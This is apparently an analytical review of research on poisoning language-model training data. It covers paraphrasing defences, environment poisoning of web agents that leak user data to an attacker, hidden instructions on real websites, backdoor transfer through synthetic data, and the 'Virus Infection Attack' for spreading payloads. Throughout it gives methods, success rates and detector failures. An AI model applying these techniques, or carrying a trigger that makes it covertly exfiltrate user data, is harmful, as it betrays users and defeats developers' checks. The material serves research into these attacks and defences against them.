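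A rough calculation suggests that a generator would not often write a question about the comment. In the megadocs study, the average web document was 1,243 tokens long, or roughly 930 words, so a comment of 37.5 words would make up 4% of it. If a generator wrote five questions spread evenly over the text, at least one would concern the comment in about 18% of documents, much lower than the 65.3% for paraphrasing. If the attacker wrote the whole page, every question would be about the attacker's text.

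The exact prompt probably matters too. One prompt that Niklaus and colleagues tested asks for a table of the document's key information and then a single question based on the table. A comment would reach the question only if the model selected it for the table and then again for the question. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) had a model rewrite a page's information as a question-and-answer conversation, which seems more likely to include everything. However, Yu and Xiong point out that one widely used question-and-answer method does nothing to keep the generator faithful to its source, and that much of the method's benefit probably comes from the generator's existing knowledge. Such a generator might correct a false claim about a famous company, but it would have no prior information about an invented travel agency.

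Repeated rewriting should remove more poison. If each pass independently kept 65.3% of claims, 28% would be left after three. The real figure may be higher, because later passes have less to change once a claim is in encyclopaedic prose. *OpenMarkX* (2025) offers a comparison for patterns in the wording itself. It tested two watermarks, statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that let software recognise its output. Detectors recognised 25% and 32% of the marked passages after one paraphrase, and 12% and 17% after three.

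### Rewriting as a partial defence

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested whether rewriting training data protects the model trained on it. They rewrote every example in datasets containing five kinds of backdoor, then trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the results. Without rewriting, the average attack success rate was 74.6%. Plain paraphrasing reduced it to 41.0%, still more than half the original rate.

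The drop is smaller than one might expect, given that paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini removed more than nine in ten triggers. This may be because the harmful answers remained after their triggers were removed, and made the models more willing to help with any harmful request. The models would then give harmful answers to the test prompts whether or not they had learned the trigger. Some known backdoors also use an ordinary phrase as the trigger, such as a company's name, which paraphrasing may well leave in place.

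The results for poison without a trigger fit the first explanation. Halloran and Bhatt trained the same models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful. The models then complied with an average of 69% of harmful requests, up from 13% before training. Paraphrasing the examples lowered the average only to 62%, and it did not help in two of the four models.

A different prompt worked much better. For each training example, the researchers retrieved similar harmless examples from a trusted dataset, showed them to the rewriting model and told it to remove harmful content. Average compliance fell to 31%, and the backdoors' success rate to 30.7%. This method works because the rewriting model can recognise a harmful answer. It would be less useful against a recommendation for Quillfeather Tours, which looks harmless.

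Some poison survives rewriting even when it is neither an explicit claim nor a particular string. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it gave short answers to tens of thousands of ordinary prompts. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject and had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase the rest. GPT-4.1, trained on the paraphrases, named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 44% of tests, compared with 50% when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data. Paraphrasing had a larger effect when the subject was Stalin, reducing the rate from 33% to 8%. The researchers suspect that subtle habits of wording and framing carry the preference, but they have not identified them. Every answer in these datasets came from the biased model, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect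 of a few bad pages in a large crawl.

Even where rewriting removes a trigger, the developer has to discard the original page to benefit fully. Rewriting can also weaken an earlier defence, the quality filter. Yu and Xiong rewrote both pages that a quality filter would have kept and pages it would have rejected, then applied the filter to the rewrites. Of the rewrites that passed, 63.5% came from pages that would have failed in their original form. In the HalfLife chain, 53% of the pages that reach the quality classifier fail it. If rewriting made all of them pass, the share of commented pages that get through filtering would rise from 5.5% to 11.6%.

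To guard against false claims in comments, it would make more sense to deal with the comments before the model rewrites the page. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping them during text extraction or filtering them separately from the main page. They also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as higher risk. They did not test these measures, and removing all comments would also deprive developers of a good deal of ordinary human conversation.

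## Agents that record training data on tampered websites

A rewriting model removes most triggers because it changes the wording around them, but recordings of AI agents preserve them because a training example includes the web page or tool result as the agent read it. An instruction hidden in a page can also lead the agent to take a harmful action, which the pipeline then saves for the next model to imitate, so the attacker doesn't have to write the harmful part of the example.

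### From browsing session to training example

Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, introduced a way to collect such recordings without human demonstrations:

1. A language model plays a plausible user of a website and explores it, reading a text version of each page and choosing one action at a time, such as a click.
2. After every four actions, up to a limit of 40, the same model describes the session so far as a task that somebody might have set, such as finding a recipe. It then judges whether the actions achieved that task. If they did, the program saves the session up to that point as a demonstration and carries on. If not, it abandons the session.
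3. For each page in a saved demonstration, the model chooses a new action, this time knowing the task.
4. Each page, together with the task and the new action, becomes a training example for another model.

Murty and colleagues ran this method on 20 websites, 15 of them live, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They obtained over 10,000 demonstrations, or about 100,000 training examples. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, uses private copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 1.0% of its tasks before training and 16.3% after training on recordings from those copies.

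One tampered page can appear in up to ten saved demonstrations if the agent opens it within the first four actions. But the downstream model learns the actions from step 3, so the hidden instruction has to influence the generator in that step too. The check in step 2 offers little protection, because an agent can leak data and still complete its task.

### Testing the attack

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested how an attacker could plant a backdoor in an agent trained this way. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first supplies a dataset that already contains poisoned examples. The second publishes a backdoored model, which a developer then trains further on clean data. The third changes a website or tool that the generator uses during collection, without editing the dataset directly. In each case, the backdoor makes the agent send the user's details,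 or the task the user set, to the attacker's server.

The researchers call the third attack environment poisoning. The tampered content combines an instruction for the generator to leak data with harmless-looking text that serves as the trigger. If the generator follows the instruction, the recording pairs the trigger with the leak, and the downstream model learns to leak data when it encounters the trigger. A hidden instruction normally affects only the agent that reads it, but this one also affects every copy of the trained model.

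The experiments used WebArena and τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which the agent can look up and change orders. For τ-bench, a compromised tool returned the instruction along with its result. For WebArena, the researchers followed the NNetNav method and added text that an agent would read but a person would not see in a browser. They tampered only with test environments, not live websites.

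| Benchmark and downstream model | Training data | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | No agent training | – | 22.6% |
| τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | Clean recordings | – | 41.7% |
| τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% finished poisoned examples | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| τ-bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% poisoned through a tool (200 of 4,000) | 100% | 43.8% |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | No agent training | – | 0.6% |
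| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% poisoned through pages (1,242 of 54,000) | 91.7% | 16.3% |

The poisoned models did better on ordinary tasks than the untrained ones, which Boisvert and colleagues stress, but this mostly shows that training on recordings works. It is fairer to compare them with models trained on clean recordings. On τ-bench, the model trained through the tampered tool scored two points higher than the clean one, which is within the margin of error. The model trained on finished poisoned examples scored six points lower, which could also be chance. The WebArena score matches the score Murty and colleagues reported for the same Llama model with clean recordings, although they tested it on 812 tasks and Boisvert and colleagues used a subset of 165. A developer who looked only at task scores would have no reason to suspect either model trained on tampered recordings.

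The attack was less reliable on a smaller model. When finished poisoned examples made up 5% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen leaked data in 47% of τ-bench tests, and it took 25% to bring the rate close to 100%. Both models learned the backdoor from retail tasks, but when the trigger appeared in airline tasks, the larger model leaked data 82% of the time and the smaller one 1%.

### Planting examples or tampering with pages

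On τ-bench, the same share of poisoned examples had almost the same effect whether the attacker or the generator wrote them. The two attacks differ mainly in the access and effort they require.

An attacker who writes finished examples can use every one, as when Boisvert and colleagues edited existing recordings and got one poisoned example from each edit. But the attacker then has to get a developer to use the dataset. Tampering with a page requires no contact with the developer, but many attempts may fail because the generator has to open the page and obey the instruction, and the recording has to pass any filters. For their ordinary τ-bench data, the researchers kept only sessions in which the agent completed its task. This common filter would keep a session containing a leak as long as the agent went on to complete the task.

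Boisvert and colleagues do not report how often the generator read tampered content without producing a poisoned example, so the number of attempts behind their results is unknown. If each successful encounter gives one example, 1,242 poisoned examples would take about 2,500 encounters at a success rate of 50%, and about 25,000 at 5%. The attacker would need fewer pages than that, since an agent may return to the same site hundreds of times.

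### How common hidden instructions are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched real websites for instructions to AI systems. They scanned 1.2 billion URLs, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, for 3,963 typical phrasings and checked the matches, largely by hand. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. Those searches targeted the phrasings directly, so only the crawl gives an idea of how common the instructions are.

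Very few of these instructions resemble the attack in *Malice in Agentland*. More than half are meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. About 4,100 are objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 are meant to expose bots. Only 13 are requests for confidential information, and the researchers did not identify planting a backdoor as a purpose. Many of the disruptive instructions are aimed at scrapers, so some of the people who wrote them may well want to spoil training data, but nonsense output would not teach a model to respond to a trigger.

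The survey shows that collectors of web data will come across hidden instructions, but an agent that opened 54,000 random pages would, on average, find them on fewer than one. About half of the instructions are in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page, and an agent reading the page's text would not see them. Hidden instructions are also rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, and the live sites in the NNetNav collection were mostly well-known ones such as Amazon and BBC News. To get hundreds of poisoned examples into a dataset, an attacker would have to tamper with sites that the developer's agents are likely to visit often.

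Most models also ignored the instructions they were shown. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 pages, each containing a different instruction and presented in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of trials with plain text and in 1.1% with a structured snapshot, the format closest to what web agents read. At 1.1%, models would have to encounter such instructions about 113,000 times to give an attacker 1,242 poisoned examples. The WebArena attack must have worked better than that, since poisoned examples made up 2.3% of everything the researchers kept. This isn't surprising, because they wrote their instruction for a particular kind of agent, whereas most website owners have no particular model in mind. Summarising a page also gives a model no opportunity to misuse a tool, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often agents would follow such instructions.

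The plain-text results are more relevant to pipelines that rewrite web pages. Small models followed 8% of the instructions in that format. A billion pages would include about 8,000 with an instruction. At the 8% rate, a small rewriting model would produce roughly 650 altered rewrites from them before any filtering. Most of these rewrites would probably be gibberish or off-topic text.

These figures are a lower bound because the search could miss unusual wording, other languages and text in images, and because a site can show an instruction to AI agents while hiding it from Common Crawl. The instructions also tend to stay in place. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026.

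### Checks on the data and the trained agent

Boisvert and colleagues tried several defences. They screened the training data with guardrail models, which are built to recognise harmful text, but these flagged poisoned examples about as often as clean ones, or less often. Two guardrails that monitored the trained web agent also made little difference. The attack success rate was 84.6% with one and 92.7% with the other, compared with 91.7% without either. Agents often have good reason to send data to a server, so a guardrail that checks the action in isolation has little evidence of an attack.

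General-purpose models gave mixed results as judges of the agents' actions. GPT-5 mini caught every leak on WebArena without a false alarm, but on τ-bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. The larger GPT-5 caught only 29% of the WebArena leaks. The researchers attribute the difference between the benchmarks to context, but their instructions to the judge also differed, since only the WebArena version listed data theft among the things to look for. A judge with better instructions might do better on τ-bench, and GPT-5 mini might be useful for screening web recordings before training.

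The researchers also tried to remove a backdoor by training the poisoned model further on clean data. They took a τ-bench model whose original training data was half poisoned and trained it on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. On WebArena, it remained near 100% after thousands of clean examples. This is probably because clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not teach the model to respond to it differently.

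This test was demanding because the original data contained ten times the share of poison used in the tool attack. The τ-bench retraining also used a learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the model) one-tenth of the original. Stronger retraining or a weaker backdoor might give a different result. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether a harmful agent action can survive all later training when the poison enters during pretraining.

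### A detector that flags almost everything

The last defence, from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), is a detector that needs no examples of the attack. It subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and finds the 40 main directions of change in each layer. Each direction may correspond to something the model learned during fine-tuning, including a backdoor. As the model processes an input, the detector measures how closely the model's internal activations align with each direction. It first records the range of these values on ordinary inputs, then flags any token whose value falls outside that range for any direction.

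In the original tests, the detector caught 93% to 100% of inputs containing a trigger and gave false alarms on less than 1% of harmless ones. Zhong and Raghunathan also proved a limit on false alarms. If *n* inputs come from the same source, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low in a given direction is about 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance of an alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*, so the limit falls as the detector sees more ordinary inputs. The proof doesn't apply to inputs from a different source, which may set new highs and lows for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

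When Boisvert and colleagues ran the detector on their retrained agents, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-bench and 100% on WebArena. They attribute the false alarms to a mismatch between the inputs used to set the ranges and those used for testing. For τ-bench, they had set the ranges mostly with general conversations about using tools, then tested the detector on airline tasks. Length may also have contributed, since a single token outside the ranges triggers an alarm and an agent may read thousands of tokens on one page.

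Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks, ten of which contain a trigger. At the τ-bench rates, the detector would raise about 9,700 alarms, and a reviewer would have to check 970 of them for each real attack. If the developer blocked every flagged task instead, the agent would do almost no work. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be about 110 alarms, one in eleven of them real, which a small team could manage. On WebArena, the alarms carried no information, because a program that flagged every task would have scored exactly the same.

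Setting the ranges with inputs closer to the agent's real work should reduce the false alarms. But the developer would then need clean examples of every kind of task users might request, which is feasible for an airline's booking assistant but much harder for an agent that browses the open web.

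## Why ordinary poison rarely passes through clean prompts

Poison in an upstream model's training data reaches the synthetic data only if a prompt draws it out. Liang and colleagues measured how often that happens when the attacker has no influence over the prompts. In most of their tests, the poison almost never reached the synthetic data, because few prompts had anything to do with the attacker's subject.

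### High success upstream, few poisoned answers

The upstream model was Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues trained it on 4,000 or 5,000 examples from public instruction sets, and 2% of the examples were poisoned. They then had it answer other prompts from the same sets.

They first tried three kinds of poison without a trigger. One changed how the model spoke about a politician, one taught it a false value for the constant *e*, and one made it name a particular technology company as the best. They planted each kind either as plain text or as a question with its answer. They then tried five known backdoor methods, each with three payloads that made the model answer harmful requests, reply negatively, or refuse to help. The triggers included rare strings, a phrase about the date and, in Yan and colleagues' method, a topic.

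| Poison | Upstream attack success rate | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| False value of *e*, plain text | 84.2% | 1.10% |
| False value of *e*, question and answer | 100% | 0.22% |
| Biased recommendation, plain text | 0% | 0.02% |
| Biased recommendation, question and answer | 5.3% | 0.06% |
| Five backdoors, harmful answers | 84.9–89.9% | 0–0.12% |
| Five backdoors, negative replies | 24.5–100% | 0–0.45% |
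| Five backdoors, refusals | 54–100% | 0–0.40% |

For the politician, the infection rates were 0% and 0.20%. The paper's text reports infection rates below 0.1%, but 9 of the 21 rates in its tables are higher. All 21 are lower than the 2% share of poison in the upstream model's training data. If the synthetic sets were as large as the training sets, the highest rate would equal 55 poisoned answers out of 5,000, and none of the others would equal more than 18.

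The results for the biased recommendation are the least informative, because the upstream model had hardly learned the payload and so had little to pass on. The backdoors are a better test, because most of them worked on nearly every prompt that contained the trigger. The synthetic data was still almost clean.

### How often prompts raise the subject

Liang and colleagues looked for the cause by searching more than 4.3 million prompts for the subjects of their attacks. In Tulu 3, a general collection of 939,343 prompts, 0.09% were relevant by one count and 0.24% by another. The share was 0.23% in a set of 160,800 prompts for safety training and rounded to 0.00% in 3.2 million reasoning problems.

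These shares lead to a simple approximation. Let *r* be the share of prompts that raise the poisoned subject or contain the trigger, and let *a* be the upstream model's attack success rate on such prompts. Then:

- infection rate ≈ *ra*

If *r* is 0.24% and *a* is 100%, a developer who collects 5,000 answers gets 12 poisoned ones. If the attack works half the time, the developer gets 6. The upstream model was trained on 100 poisoned examples in a set of the same size, so even if the attack always works, the number of poisoned examples falls by about 88% in this step.

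The approximation fails for the false value of *e*. Fewer than 0.005% of the reasoning problems counted as relevant, so it predicts an infection rate below 0.005%, but the measured rates were 0.22% and 1.10%. The paper doesn't identify the cause. The search may have been too narrow, since a compound interest problem can lead a model to use *e* even if the problem doesn't mention it. Or the model may have stated the false value in answers where it did not belong. This seems more likely for the plain-text version, because that poison was not tied to any question.

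A fuller formula allows for the second possibility. If *b* is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers contain the payload anyway, then:

- infection rate = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

Because *r* is so small, even a low *b* matters. At *r* = 0.24% and *a* = 100%, unrelated answers would contribute as much poison as relevant ones if about one in 400 of them contained the payload. Ordinary poison usually keeps *b* close to zero, since an attacker wants the model to behave normally everywhere else. Liang and colleagues later designed poison that raises *b* on purpose.

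Data with a low infection rate can still be unsafe. Liang and colleagues concluded that models trained on such data were unlikely to be affected, and in their follow-up test ordinary poison did lose much of its effect in the next model. But at *r* = 0.24%, a set of 52,000 answers could contain up to 125 poisoned ones, more than twice the 52 that Yan and colleagues used to make a model more negative about one topic. The poisoned answers would also be concentrated on the attacker's subject. If *a* is close to 100%, nearly every example on that subject in the downstream model's training data contains the payload, however rare the subject is in the whole set.

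### Other tests of the same explanation

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with Llama 2 in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. They trained clean models on responses to the Alpaca prompts, a popular public set, from models with six known backdoors, including the five that Liang and colleagues used. The payload was a willingness to answer harmful requests. With the trigger present, the downstream models gave harmful answers at most 5.7% of the time, and in half the cases the trigger did not raise the rate.

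The attack was weak in five of these six upstream models, succeeding between 10% and 37% of the time, so they had less to pass on. In the sixth, it succeeded 93% of the time, but only 2% of the time in the downstream model. De Muri and colleagues found the trigger words in about 1% or fewer of the Alpaca prompts.

They had also trained the downstream models on more than text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. A developer with access to those probabilities can train another model to match them, which shows it how likely the first model was to choose other tokens. The six backdoors failed to transfer even with this extra information.

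In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) kept the upstream model fixed and changed only how many prompts contained the trigger, which neither of the other two studies did. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to refuse any request containing a short, rare string, then used each one to train a smaller model on 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts contained the string, the smaller models in all three families responded to it no differently than to six other strings of the same length.

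Only the Qwen experiments varied the number of triggered prompts. When 5% of the prompts (150) ended with the trigger string, the smaller model refused 95% of the test requests that ended with it. The model also refused 44% of requests that ended with one of the other strings, so it had learned a broader rule than the attacker intended.

When 2% of the prompts (60) contained the string, the smaller Qwen model still responded to it at almost the same rate as to the other strings. The upstream model refuses nearly every request that ends with the string, so about 2% of the synthetic answers must have been poisoned, evidently too few to teach the smaller model this backdoor. When Sumit and colleagues inserted the string at random places instead of at the end, the smaller model did not learn to distinguish it from the others at any dose, even with 300 triggered prompts.

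### When more upstream poison could help

Liang and colleagues argue from their prompt counts that an attacker could poison as much as 40% of the upstream model's training data without ever increasing the risk of more poison in the synthetic data, because the attacker doesn't control the prompts.

The approximation supports a weaker version of this. More upstream poison can raise *a* to at most 100%, so the infection rate cannot exceed *r* unless the payload starts to appear in unrelated answers. The rate may still be able to rise a lot within that limit. The biased recommendation had an upstream success rate of at most 5.3%. Raising that to 100% would increase the infection rate about nineteenfold, but only to 0.24% even with the most favourable of the prompt counts. Extra poison would achieve nothing for a backdoor that already works every time.

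The argument also assumes that the attacker has no control over the prompts, but an attacker who can plant seeds has some. The table shows how many of 5,000 answers would be poisoned if planted seeds raised the relevant share from 0.24% to 2%. These numbers are inferred from the formula, since Liang and colleagues did not test this case.

| Upstream attack success rate | 0.24% of prompts relevant | 2% of prompts relevant |
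|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 50 |
| 100% | 12 | 100 |

At the higher share, the synthetic data can be as poisoned as the upstream model's training data. Adding more upstream poison also helps the attacker more, because raising the success rate from 50% to 100% adds 50 poisoned answers, compared with six at the lower share.

The planted seeds would not have to contain the payload. If the upstream model has learned to recommend Quillfeather Tours, a seed that asks for a week's holiday plan is enough, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong with it. In the Self-Instruct formula, one such seed among 175 would make 2% of new tasks about holidays if the generator copied its subject with a probability of about 0.27, or about 0.11 with four such seeds. Nobody has measured how readily a generator copies a seed's subject, but a subject is probably easier to copy than an advert, because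 a new task can share a subject without sharing any wording.

This attack requires access to both the upstream model's training data and the seeds. An attacker who can plant complete examples may not need access to the upstream model's training data. Sumit and colleagues trained models on the same prompts without a poisoned upstream model, pairing the 150 triggered prompts with refusals and the rest with answers written by people. The Llama and Gemma models learned the backdoor almost as well as before, provided the trigger string came at the end of the prompt. The Qwen model, the smallest of the three, did not learn it.

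The relevant share can also be high without planted seeds. A developer building a travel assistant would collect mostly travel questions, so an upstream model that promotes a travel agency could put its payload into a large part of the data. Liang and colleagues' low estimates come from broad collections and are weak evidence about specialised ones.

### Triggers that ordinary inputs already contain

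An attacker who cannot change the prompts can choose a trigger that suits those prompts. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They trained a second classifier on the first one's class probabilities for clean pictures, much as a downstream language model is trained on an upstream model's answers.

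The experiments began with four ordinary attacks, each of which adds an artificial pattern to pictures. These attacks fooled the first classifier 96% to 100% of the time, but they fooled the second less than 1% of the time because no clean picture contained the patterns.

Lee and colleagues then looked for a pattern that many natural pictures already share, such as a similar patch of pixels in one corner. They mislabeled the pictures that had it without changing the images. Some of the clean pictures used to train the second classifier happened to contain the pattern, and the first classifier's response to them linked it to the attacker's class. When the researchers added the pattern to other pictures, the second classifier chose that class 94.8% to 99.0% of the time (the paper's text gives a figure above 96%, but one of the four results is lower).

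| Inputs used to train the second classifier | Attack success rate, corner patch | Attack success rate, coarse image pattern |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, a different set of photographs | 100% | 100% |
| Computer-generated images | 94.8% | 100% |
| 50 classes, including the attacker's | 94.7% | 100% |
| 50 classes, without the attacker's | 0% | 0% |

The backdoor still passed to the second classifier when it trained on unfamiliar inputs, even computer-generated images that left it only about 15% accurate on ordinary pictures. The backdoor disappeared when the researchers removed all pictures of the attacker's class. Lee and colleagues argue that the remaining pictures no longer supported the planted rule. This explanation is less convincing for the corner patch, because they found it spread fairly evenly across classes, so many of the remaining pictures should still have contained it. The second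 classifier may have had little reason to choose a class that was missing from its data. The contrast with the four artificial patterns is better evidence, since those attacks worked just as well on the first classifier.

De Muri and colleagues found something similar in language models. They built a trigger from three everyday words that rarely occur together. When only one of the words appeared, the upstream model behaved normally, but its output probabilities shifted slightly towards the payload, and the downstream model learned from that shift. In one test, a Llama 2 model trained this way replied in French, as the attacker intended, to 63% of prompts with the full trigger and 2% of those without it.

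They also tested whether the prompts were responsible by removing every prompt that contained any of the three words, then restoring these prompts in stages. The more they restored, the more often the backdoor worked in the downstream model. The clean prompts almost never contained the full trigger, so the backdoor's success in this test depended on how often the prompts contained parts of it.

Some poison has no trigger and is not limited to one subject, so any prompt may draw it out. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted biases such as advertisements, phishing links and insecure code. When the bias was not aimed at a particular task, it appeared 6.0 to 29.2 times as often in the downstream model as in the upstream one on unseen tasks. A ratio like this can be large because the upstream rate was tiny,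 but it still means that a planted behaviour can become more common as it passes from one model to the next.

### What a count of payloads misses

Liang and colleagues' formal definition of the infection rate counts the payload only if it appears as a string of text in the answer, so it could miss a paraphrase. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* when they tested downstream models for a refusal backdoor. Searching for the exact refusal sentence gave an attack success rate of 0% for every model. When another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, the highest rate was 85.5%, because the models had learned to refuse in their own words.

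The 85.5% figure came from a model trained to match output probabilities. Models trained only on the upstream model's written answers refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for models with no such training. This agrees with the result from Liang and colleagues, whose pipeline also used written answers. Matching probabilities raised the average to 20.5%, although the training data contained no examples of the backdoor in action.

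A trigger made of common words gave the highest rate, as De Muri and colleagues' work would predict. But rarer triggers also transferred to the same model, which refused 42% to 46% of requests containing them. De Muri and colleagues saw almost no transfer with rare triggers. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two studies used different models and payloads, and Mansurov and colleagues trained most of their models only once.

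Generated data can also carry a planted trait without mentioning it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed a weak backdoor between copies of one base model using only lists of numbers. Searching those lists for the payload would give an infection rate of zero.

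## Poison designed to be copied into unrelated outputs

Ordinary poison mostly stays out of synthetic data because few prompts raise its subject, and an attacker who doesn't control the prompts can't change that. Liang and colleagues designed the Virus Infection Attack to get the payload into answers to unrelated prompts instead.

### A payload inside ordinary answers

An ordinary attacker who wants to promote the travel agency Quillfeather Tours plants questions about holidays, with answers that recommend it. In the Virus Infection Attack, the attacker adds the recommendation to existing answers on other subjects. An answer about lentil soup, for example, keeps its recipe but gains a sentence among the steps praising the agency. A model trained on such examples learns that the sentence can appear in almost any answer, instead of connecting the agency with holidays, so it writes the sentence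 in reply to a developer's clean prompts.

Liang and colleagues describe a good place and wording for the payload with three probabilities:

- *N* is the probability that a clean model, at that point in the answer, would write the text that originally came next. It is high in the middle of a set phrase and low where the answer could continue in many ways.
- *P* is the probability that the poisoned model writes the payload there.
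- *C* is the probability that the poisoned model, having written the payload, goes on with the rest of the original answer.

The attack aims for a high value of

- *PC* / *N*

A low *N* means the text is open to interruption. *C* limits disruption to the rest of the answer, because a payload that derailed it would make the data worse and easier to spot. The researchers derived the formula for a model that has fitted its training data perfectly, and they chose the position and wording separately, which is simpler but may miss the best combination. The formula therefore indicates which insertions should spread but does not predict an infection rate.

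### Infection rates with 2% poison

The setup was the same as in the tests of ordinary poison, with at most 100 poisoned examples in the upstream model's training data. The table shows the share of synthetic answers that contained the payload.

| Where the payload was planted | Attack on a politician | False value of *e* | Biased recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
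| End of the answer | 78.0% | 0.2% | 73.4% |
| Random position | 65.1% | 40.4% | 66.7% |
| Searched position, first version | 72.4% | 28.7% | 66.1% |
| Searched position, second version | 85.6% | 62.4% | 87.8% |
| First version, in related answers only | 57.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| The same, blended into its context | 23.0% | 14.5% | 58.0% |

The two versions of the search differ in how much text they examine at each candidate position. For the last row, another language model wrote linking sentences around the payload to make it fit.

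Ordinary poison had reached at most 1.1% of the answers in these three scenarios. A payload designed to be copied, planted in 2% of the upstream answers, appeared in up to 88% of the synthetic ones. Liang and colleagues write that the share was much higher than 2% in every configuration, but four results in the table are below 2%.

A model that matched its training data exactly would put the payload in about 2% of its answers. Much of the excess probably comes from how models generate text. Where an answer could continue in a thousand ways, no single continuation is common, so a sentence the attacker repeated many times may be the most likely one. A generator that favours likely text will then write it far more than 2% of the time. A long answer also has many points where the payload could appear. If the chance were 2.5% at each of 50 points, 72% of answers would contain it.

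Payloads planted at the start of an answer hardly spread, possibly because the start is a single point closely tied to the question. The end is also a single point, but planting the payload there worked very well in two scenarios and failed in the third. In the model's training data, almost the only text that follows a finished answer is the payload, so a model that doesn't stop promptly will probably write it. In the third scenario, a false value of *e* was planted in long mathematical solutions. Their fixed closing format may leave no room for another sentence, or the model may have reached its length limit before it finished.

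These results only partly support the formula. The search is meant to find positions with a low *N*, but compared with random placement, its first version was no better in one scenario, slightly better in another and clearly worse in the third. The second version beat random placement in all three. Blending should raise *P* by making the payload more natural, but it reduced the infection rate from 58% to 23% for the politician and from 57% to 14% for the false value of *e*. The linking sentences differed from one example to the next, so the model may have had fewer identical passages to memorise.

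The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the developer's prompts came from the same collections as the upstream training data. De Muri and colleagues built their own backdoors for particular sets of prompts and found that a backdoor usually transferred better when the attacker had guessed the developer's dataset correctly. Preparing a backdoor for several datasets made it work across more of them, but tended to weaken it on any one. The Virus Infection Attack might likewise spread less if the developer's prompts were unlike the upstream training data.

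### The cost to the original attack

Embedding the payload can weaken the attack on the upstream model. When Liang and colleagues planted criticism of the politician as questions and answers, the upstream attack success rate was 100%. With embedded payloads, it was between 27% and 78%, depending on the variant. The model had learned to insert the criticism into unrelated text, which is different from giving it in answer to a question about the politician.

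Embedding barely weakened the attack using the false value of *e*, if at all, and it made the biased recommendation much more successful. The recommendation's upstream success rate rose from at most 5% with ordinary poison to between 63% and 95% with embedded poison, except when the payload came at the start. Liang and colleagues nevertheless list it among the attacks that embedding weakened. All the success rates for these three scenarios correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 41 or 19, so the tests were probably that small, and a ten-point gap between two variants may be chance.

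The drawback was clearer with backdoors. The researchers embedded each backdoor by turning every poisoned question and answer into a passage of plain text and placing it inside an ordinary answer. They also tried embedding only half of the poisoned examples and planting the rest in the usual way. The table gives averages over the five backdoor methods, calculated from the published results.

| Payload | Measure | Ordinary poison | Embedded | Half of each |
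|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Upstream attack success | 86% | 89% | 83% |
| Harmful answers | Infection rate | 0.04% | 54% | 44% |
| Negative replies | Upstream attack success | 84% | 48% | 94% |
| Negative replies | Infection rate | 0.2% | 60% | 64% |
| Refusals | Upstream attack success | 90% | 46% | 93% |
| Refusals | Infection rate | 0.1% | 54% | 61% |

Embedding roughly halved the success of two payloads, and the mixture restored it. The mixture did not reduce the infection rate for those two payloads, even with only half as many embedded examples. The infection rate is evidently not proportional to the number of embedded examples in this range, and 1% of embedded poison may be enough to put the payload in most answers.

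The results for harmful answers are hard to interpret. Three of the five ordinary backdoors had exactly the same success rate, 85.86%, and the paper gives no rate for an unpoisoned model. The researchers started from a pretrained Llama 3, and a model without safety training may answer many harmful requests even without poisoning.

### What the downstream models learned

The infection rate describes only the synthetic data, and the paper has much less evidence on whether that data changes the next model. Liang and colleagues state in their abstract that the method raises attack success in downstream models to levels comparable to those in the upstream ones. But both of their results tables report only upstream success and infection rates. Downstream success appears only in a graph, for a test that passes synthetic data through five model generations, and no table lists success rates for each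 payload after one round.

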